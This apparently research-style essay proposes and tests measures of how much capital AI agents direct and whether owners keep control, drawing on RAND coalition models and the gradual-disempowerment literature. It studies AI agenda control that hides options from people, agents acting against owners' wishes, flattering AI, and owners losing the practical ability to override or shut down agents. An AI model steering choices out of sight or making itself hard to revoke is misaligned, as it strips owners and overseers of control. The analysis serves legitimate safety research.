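In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) observe that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking how people lose the capacity to make decisions as AI takes on more of them. They build their own from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. The basic unit is a decisive coalition, a group that can settle a matter if its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. They propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

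One example is the three-key wallet that an AI agent shares with two employees, here called Ana and Ben. The table compares this wallet with three variations.

| Wallet | Minimal coalitions for a payment | With no person | With no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the agent, Ana and Ben | Agent and Ana; agent and Ben; Ana and Ben | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| A second agent takes over Ben's key | Both agents; first agent and Ana; second agent and Ana | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
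| Nobody replaces Ben, and both remaining keys are necessary | Agent and Ana | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Any one of the agent, Ana and Ben | Agent; Ana; Ben | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Two of the changes match mechanisms in the model. When a second agent takes over Ben's key, an AI joins the people who decide, which Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement. When nobody replaces Ben, fewer people take part, which they call human disenfranchisement. The minimal coalitions have two members before and after either change, so the effect is visible in their composition but not their size. In the original wallet Ana and Ben could pay without the agent, but after either change no payment can happen without an AI.

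The wedge doesn't capture all of this. After Ben leaves without a replacement, the agent can block every payment, but the balance still doesn't count as AI-directed, just as it didn't in the original wallet. A record of shared powers would show the change, but the total would stay the same.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas. Requiring a person in every minimal coalition would rule out the wallet with two agents but permit the original wallet and the one that only the agent and Ana can use. To let people act without AI, the rule would instead have to require at least one coalition of only people.

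The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. After Ben leaves, the wallet has only one minimal coalition for payments, and Ana is one of its two members. A falling number of coalitions is therefore a warning sign of concentrated power in general, and researchers would need to check who the members are before concluding that AI had taken over.

The third mechanism is agenda control, in which the AI chooses the options that people see. An agent without any key might read offers from forty suppliers and show Ana and Ben the best three. Ana and Ben would still be the only minimal coalition, and the agent would add nothing to the wedge. Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) describes this as the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about the options the AI excluded. The company could measure it by occasionally showing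 Ana and Ben all forty offers. If they chose one of the 37 excluded offers a quarter of the time, the shortlist would be determining the supplier in roughly a quarter of their purchases.

Counting coalitions ignores the amount of money, so a wallet with $200 counts the same as one with $2 million. A measure could combine coalitions with dollar amounts. Suppose the four wallets in the table hold $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $4 million, in that order. AI agents could spend the $6 million in the second and fourth wallets without a person. People could not spend the $5 million in the second and third wallets without an AI.

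Coalitions also describe formal authority better than real authority. In the invented economy's loan book, an officer can approve any loan without the AI, so the only minimal coalition is the officer alone. Yet the AI in effect decides 80% of the lending. Coleman (1968) described a similar limit in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, an earlier RAND paper on the power that rules confer. He wrote that such an analysis doesn't provide a basis for predicting behaviour but is useful in making predictions.

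Boudreaux also suggests tracking behaviour, including how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. A reviewer who rarely overrides the AI is probably still deciding for herself if she spends half an hour on each file, but probably isn't if she spends twenty seconds. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making.

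### What existing indicators count

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proposing a measure of AI direction. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and states through many small steps in AI adoption. Its suggested metrics include the scale of unsupervised AI spending and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

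Unsupervised spending would exclude a purchase that a person approves, so it applies a test like the condition about fresh decisions. But it measures a flow, so the AI in fund A could direct $20 million all year and show no spending if it kept the same shares. Conversely, an agent that pays bills might spend $10 million in a year without directing any of it, because the invoices left it no choice.

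A share of major decisions has a different weakness, because it ignores the size of each decision. If a company made nine acquisitions of $10 million each and one of $900 million, and an AI chose the nine, it would have made 90% of the decisions but directed only 9% of the money. Weighting decisions by value would fix this for acquisitions, but a decision to close a research laboratory or change a pricing policy would be harder to value.

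Other projects measure how far AI has spread. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses public statistics on AI investment, adoption by firms, robots, computing and energy, and changes in the labour market. It calculates growth rates and concentration from them to test whether economic action is moving from people to software and machines, but does not claim that the transition is complete. Its investment figures cover money that people put into AI rather than money that AI puts into other things. A $1 billion data centre that people plan and run would add $1 billion to AI investment without adding to AI-directed capital.

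*Tracking AI Influence*, a website inspired by the idea of gradual disempowerment, collects indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems. It covers much more than capital, including work, government and companionship. The wedge could be one of the economic indicators on a site like this.

In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, Krueger objects that many proposed metrics don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, for example, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered in an important sense. Adoption figures have this problem in the invented economy. Four of its five parts use AI, so its measured adoption rate would be 80%. If the AI in A became an adviser and a manager examined its every suggestion, the wedge would fall from 50 points to 30, but the adoption rate would still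 be 80%.

The wedge answers only part of Krueger's objection, because it separates advice from direction but doesn't separate direction the owner welcomes from direction she regrets. Krueger suggests combining metrics with other evidence, such as interviews with the AI's users, and also considers whether those users can predict what the system will do. Interviews could also help with the wedge, since an investor could explain whether she picked a strategy or left the choice to her agent, which an account's trading history may not show.

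### What current data can fill in

For American stock funds, Form 13F already supplies much of the data the formula needs. The SEC's original rule required managers to file the form annually, and they now file it more often. They could add the AI's share of investment discretion and of voting authority to the form without a new reporting system.

But the form covers only some of the capital. A manager has to file if it exercises discretion over at least $100 million of the listed securities, so neither fund in the invented economy would appear unless its manager also ran other money. The list is mainly exchange-traded shares and funds, and excludes ordinary mutual funds. Managers may omit a holding of fewer than 10,000 shares if it is worth less than $200,000. People who invest for themselves don't file, even if AI agents direct their investments.

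Retail brokers are adding AI agents faster than anyone is measuring their use. Faridi (2026), in *Scalable Capital To Allow AI Agents To Manage Investment Portfolios*, reports that the broker now lets clients link their accounts to assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which can analyse their holdings and execute trades. The company has more than a million customers. That count is an upper limit on how many could have linked an assistant, but it is a poor guide to how much money the assistants direct, because a client who only asks Claude to explain her portfolio adds nothing to that amount.

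Crypto has better public records of transactions, but its products are labelled more loosely. MPost's *Cambrian Report* (2026) summarises a survey by Cambrian Network, an AI infrastructure company, of products that manage users' money or advise them. Agents' payments over x402, a payment system for software, had reached $50 million, which is again a measure of volume. Many of the products are labelled agents although some run on fixed algorithms, and the survey found that large-scale decisions about where to put capital still rely mostly on deterministic models. If those are formulas anyone could work through, adding up the money in "agentic" products would greatly overstate the capital that AI directs. Cambrian has a commercial interest in the growth of this market.

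Data on company cash and bank lending are harder to get. Treasury permissions are stored in each company's software, and outsiders can't see whether a loan officer reads the files. The Bank of England's survey can't supply the amounts or the weights. For now, a figure for the whole economy would be mostly guesses about parts like C and D, which make up $30 million of the $50 million in the invented example.

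A single broker would be a more realistic place to start. Suppose its customers have $10 billion, and its settings show that agents can place orders without confirmation in accounts worth $400 million. The broker could sample 200 of those accounts, with each account's chance of selection proportional to its size, and ask the customers to share their instructions. If 120 of them, or 60%, had left the agent a material choice, AI would direct about $240 million, or 2.4% of customers' assets. Sampling error alone would put the figure between about $213 million and $267 million. Refusals could cause a larger error, particularly if the customers who refused had delegated the most.

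## Whether AI direction means owners have lost control

If the share of a broker's customer assets directed by AI rose from 2.4% this year to 24% in five years, the customers might have found a cheap way to get what they want from their savings, or they might have lost the ability to get it. The wedge would grow by the same amount in both cases, so its growth alone would not show whether the customers had lost control.

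Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect the worse outcome. In what they call relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy, and may even grow richer, while their influence over the economy shrinks. (In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basic necessities.) Wages fall towards zero as a share of output, so people live on income from capital or payments from the state, and AI makes more and more of the decisions. Eventually, nearly all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as huge computing centres running calculations of no use to people, while measured growth remains very high.

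Kulveit and colleagues don't use the wedge, but their argument can be restated in terms of it:

1. AI directs a rising share of capital.
2. Its choices depart from what the owners would want.
3. The owners can't detect the departures, or can't correct them.
4. The owners therefore lose influence over what their capital does, although they keep their wealth.

A growing wedge would confirm the rising share, but everything after that needs separate evidence.

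### More direction can mean more power for the owner

Competition is the main reason to expect AI's share to rise. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems will eventually make faster and better decisions about investments and suppliers, and that firms insisting on close human oversight will fall behind. Copying an AI system also costs far less than training another expert. The prediction is reasonable, but nobody can check it against a trend until someone has measured the wedge at least twice.

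Krueger's complaint that adoption figures mix empowering and disempowering uses also applies to a rising wedge. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, he considers formal measures of empowerment, which roughly assess how wide a range of goals a person could achieve. He warns that someone with a remote control for the whole universe isn't very powerful if she doesn't know what the buttons do. If the remote had ten unlabelled buttons, each with a different result, she could bring about any of the ten results but would have only a one-in-ten chance of getting the one she wanted.

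Krueger therefore suggests asking whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the picture in her head is empowered, whereas one who prompts an image generator and keeps the best result is more like a curator. Investors can differ in the same way. Suppose Maria tells her agent to avoid tobacco companies, keep a year's spending in cash and never put more than 5% in one company, and her $50,000 account always meets these terms. Paul chooses among three portfolios that his agent proposes for his $50,000, and cannot predict what a different instruction would produce. The wedge is the same for both accounts, but Maria probably has more control than if she picked shares herself in the evenings, and Paul may have less. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity as a whole might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling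 AI systems.

AI could extend an owner's control beyond her lifetime. *Capital in the 22nd Century* raises the possibility that people could more fully control the wealth they leave to their descendants. The descendants would then have less control over it.

It also matters who directed the capital before. The small shareholders Berle and Means described had little say over a company when its managers were human. If the board replaced those managers with an AI agent, the wedge for that company could go from zero to 100 points, but the shareholders would lose no control unless the agent was harder to supervise or dismiss. David Manheim makes a similar objection in a comment on GideonF's post *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), writing that a majority of citizens already can't reliably get a particular data centre switched off, and that this has little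 to do with AI.

Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, agrees that investors have never had much control. Managers know the business better and have more reason to focus on it, so ownership mostly lets investors prevent the worst abuses. He expects the problem to get much worse with AI managers, which would be faster and better informed than their human supervisors, and better at coordinating with one another.

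### Agents that do what they are told

If an agent always made the choices its owner would have made, it would direct her capital without reducing her influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of forum notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, similarly argues that owners as a group will keep control unless AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what people want from it. Capital owners will still receive income from their capital after wages disappear, and they can have very capable AI invest it for them, much as venture capital firms do now. Competition gives an owner a reason to let her agent run unsupervised, but not to let it own anything.

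Even if AI systems earned wages, the notes argue, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving them nothing to save. If wages stayed above that cost, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. The notes concede that only a small fraction of people may own the capital, and treat the concentration of power among them as the more convincing danger. The wedge doesn't measure that concentration. If AI directed half of all capital, the wedge would be 50 points whether a hundred people owned that capital or a hundred million did.

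The computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, argued in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told. In the comments on the notes, one co-author gives a reason: an institution's AI would follow the institution's interests, not those of the people nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has practically no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. A pension fund's agent might likewise do everything the fund's managers ask while the members' wishes never reach it.

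Another commenter objects that kings lost their powers through rebellion and the threat of it. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power partly to avoid the same fate. The example therefore shows that someone can keep a title without the power that once came with it, but it is poor evidence that owners could lose power without noticing.

An agent can also depart from its owners' wishes because their instructions are incomplete. Suppose the owners of a $200 million company tell its AI chief executive to maximise profit, and it closes a factory to save $3 million a year. If most owners would have given up the $3 million to keep the factory open, the agent has acted against their wishes while following their instructions. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect more such cases. Around 60% of American output currently pays for labour, and they argue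 that the economy serves people partly because it depends on their work. Without that dependence, pursuing profit might produce results that even the owners dislike.

Owners might also give up control knowingly. One commenter imagines people accepting a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI do as it pleases with what they had afterward. If enough people accepted such bargains, others might have to do the same to keep up.

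Part of this dispute is about what "misaligned" means. The author who replied thinks the argument works even if AI does what its developers want and approve of, but not if alignment means carrying out what humanity would want on full reflection. The notes include an attempt to build the strongest case for the paper, but their guess is still that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Neither side has evidence about real owners and their agents.

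### Noticing in time

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can monitor AI systems that do so much complicated work so quickly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* answers that owners could ask truthful AI advisers what was happening, and that a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond. A commenter points out that political leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them. In another scenario, most people choose AI that flatters them and take warnings from users of more truthful systems as attacks on their status.

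Asking owners whether they have lost control may not settle the question, at least if they are asked too early. Anthropic's research on conversations with AI found that users tended to approve of potentially disempowering exchanges at the time, but tended to rate them poorly when they seemed to have acted on the results. The research covered chats rather than investments, but members of a fund whose agent had made a ten-year bet could similarly rate the fund highly for years before they knew the outcome.

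### An off-switch that nobody uses

GideonF asks how people could permanently lose influence even if AI systems never resisted being shut down. One answer is that shutdown could be very disruptive, because companies and governments might depend on AI so heavily that no human backup could do the work. Another is that organisations that ever used their veto might lose to those that never did. In its summary of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives the example of a board that goes against its AI's advice and sees the share price plummet because the AI had a far better strategy.

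Most of the pressure on a manager not to overrule a better-performing agent would come from clients leaving. Suppose two managers each start with $100 million. One always follows its agent and earns 8% a year, and the other sometimes overrules its agent and earns 7%. After ten years they would have $216 million and $197 million, and the second manager could probably survive that gap. But if a tenth of its clients' money also left each year, it would have only about $69 million.

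But those clients are the owners. If they move their money because they prefer the higher return, only the manager has lost control of it.

Owners can still end up with a result that none of them wanted. For example, two rival companies might each earn $10 million a year while both review their agents' decisions. If only one stopped reviewing, it would earn $14 million and its rival would earn $4 million. If both stopped, each would earn $8 million. Each company earns more by stopping, whatever the other does, so both may stop and end up with less money and less control than if both had kept reviewing. GideonF likewise compares coordinating a shutdown to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of this problem.

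*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful because relatively few companies and governments would have to cooperate, and they would deal with each other repeatedly. In the example, a company that stops reviewing gains $4 million in the first year, but loses $2 million each year after that if its rival responds by stopping for good. The company therefore does better to keep reviewing if it values a dollar next year at more than about 67 cents today. If the rival takes two years to notice, the threshold rises to about 82 cents. Cooperation would be easier if each company could see whether the other was still reviewing its agents.

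### Losing the people who could take over

Owners may lose the skills to manage their capital even if they keep the legal power to revoke an agent's mandate. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to replace them. If a fund has ten investment staff, loses 15% of them each year and hires nobody, it will have about two left after ten years. Its trustees could still cancel the agent's key in ten minutes, but they might have nobody to run the fund afterwards.

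Owners who dismiss an AI agent could hire another, just as a fund that dismisses a human manager usually hires a new one. Owners therefore need fewer skills than the loss of staff suggests, but they must be able to judge a replacement, and the replacement has to behave differently. If every available agent ran on the same model, a new one might make the same choices that led the owners to dismiss the old one.

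Taking control back has worked in at least one case. The Chinese small-business lender returned final decisions to its loan officers after about three years of full automation, though that may be too short a time for people to lose their skills. Knight Capital's faulty trading system shows that a short delay in stopping software can be expensive even when everyone wants it stopped. Neither case is evidence of what happens when nobody has done a job for twenty years.

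### Rights that owners could keep

Owners can lose one kind of control over their capital and still have others. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, compares ways to share out wealth if artificial general intelligence (AGI), including robots, made most human labour worthless. It is about redistribution rather than delegation to agents, but it distinguishes several rights that an owner might have.

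| Arrangement | What citizens receive | Their say over companies | Power over equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | They elect politicians, who tax and regulate companies | None |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends, through the state | The state acts as shareholder for them | None |
| Universal basic capital | Dividends from their own assets | They vote their own shares | None |
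| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Dividends from their own assets | They vote their own shares | They can redirect, stop or even destroy particular machines |

The table runs roughly from least control to most, but Trammell and Ho stress that control has more than one dimension. A democratic state that used its fund's votes aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than millions of small, separate shareholdings would. Personal shares might carry no votes, or a minority of shareholders might be able to veto certain changes. Shareholders also keep their rights if the company moves abroad, but a government may lose its power to regulate it.

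AI agents could direct the capital under any of these arrangements. An owner who can't follow her company's daily decisions might still elect its directors, collect its dividends and stop its machines. Trammell and Ho compare the kill switch to a strike, in which workers withhold their labour. Either could give people influence even if they rarely used it.

How secure these rights would be is a separate question. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one defender of the paper argues that property would matter more if people couldn't earn wages, because someone who loses her savings today can still work. Trammell and Ho take seriously the worry that a state might stop supporting people whose labour it didn't need, but point out that rich countries already make large transfers to elderly and disabled people.

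### Telling delegation from lost control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change objectives, rules and authority. Owners can check whether those ways still work.

Owners who rarely override an AI agent may agree with its decisions, or they may be unable to change them. It helps to record how many changes the owners tried to make and how many took effect. If they ordered ten changes and nine took effect, they can evidently steer the agent. If they abandoned eight of the ten after seeing the agent's forecasts, they may have received good advice, or they may have had no affordable alternative.

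The time needed to revoke an agent's control should include the time it takes to put someone else in charge, not just to cancel a key. Owners could measure it with a drill that hands 5% of a fund to a person or a different agent for a week. The drill would also show part of the cost of revocation, such as losses from selling assets early and returns missed during the change. That cost determines which complaints are worth acting on. If an agent's unwelcome choices are as bad for an owner as losing 1% of the fund a year, and the mandate has five years left, she would revoke the mandate only if doing so cost less than about 5% of the fund.

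Finally, owners can compare outcomes with their stated wishes. They should write those wishes down specifically before the agent advises them, because Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could also change what people want. Owners who get poor results but can easily revoke the agent's authority have a remedy they haven't used yet. If the results are good but revocation is very hard, the agent is serving the owners well, but they couldn't do much if it stopped.

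Tern and Heron are two invented pension funds, compared over the same two years. The members of both have asked their trustees to avoid coal companies and keep at least a fifth of the money in assets the fund could sell within a week.

| | Tern | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, all owned by people | $100m | $100m |
| Capital that an AI agent directs | $100m | $100m |
| Wedge | 100 points | 100 points |
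| Average annual return | 6% | 9% |
| Changes the trustees ordered that took effect | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Time to put another manager in charge | 3 days | 14 months |
| Cost of doing so | $0.2m | $9m |
| Monthly checks that matched members' wishes | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

Tern's members have delegated every investment decision but kept control. The agent holds listed shares and bonds that any manager could take over, and it follows the trustees' instructions within a day.

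Heron's members have earned more but have largely lost control. Their trustees gave the agent a mandate to seek only the highest return, so it put most of the money into long-term private loans. The staff who could value those loans have left, and buyers would demand a large discount. The trustees ordered six changes but withdrew five of the orders when they saw what the changes would cost.

Heron's trustees could still regain control for $9 million, so its members haven't lost it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have no realistic way to restore their influence. Heron's members would come closer to that if other managers also stopped employing people who could value its loans.
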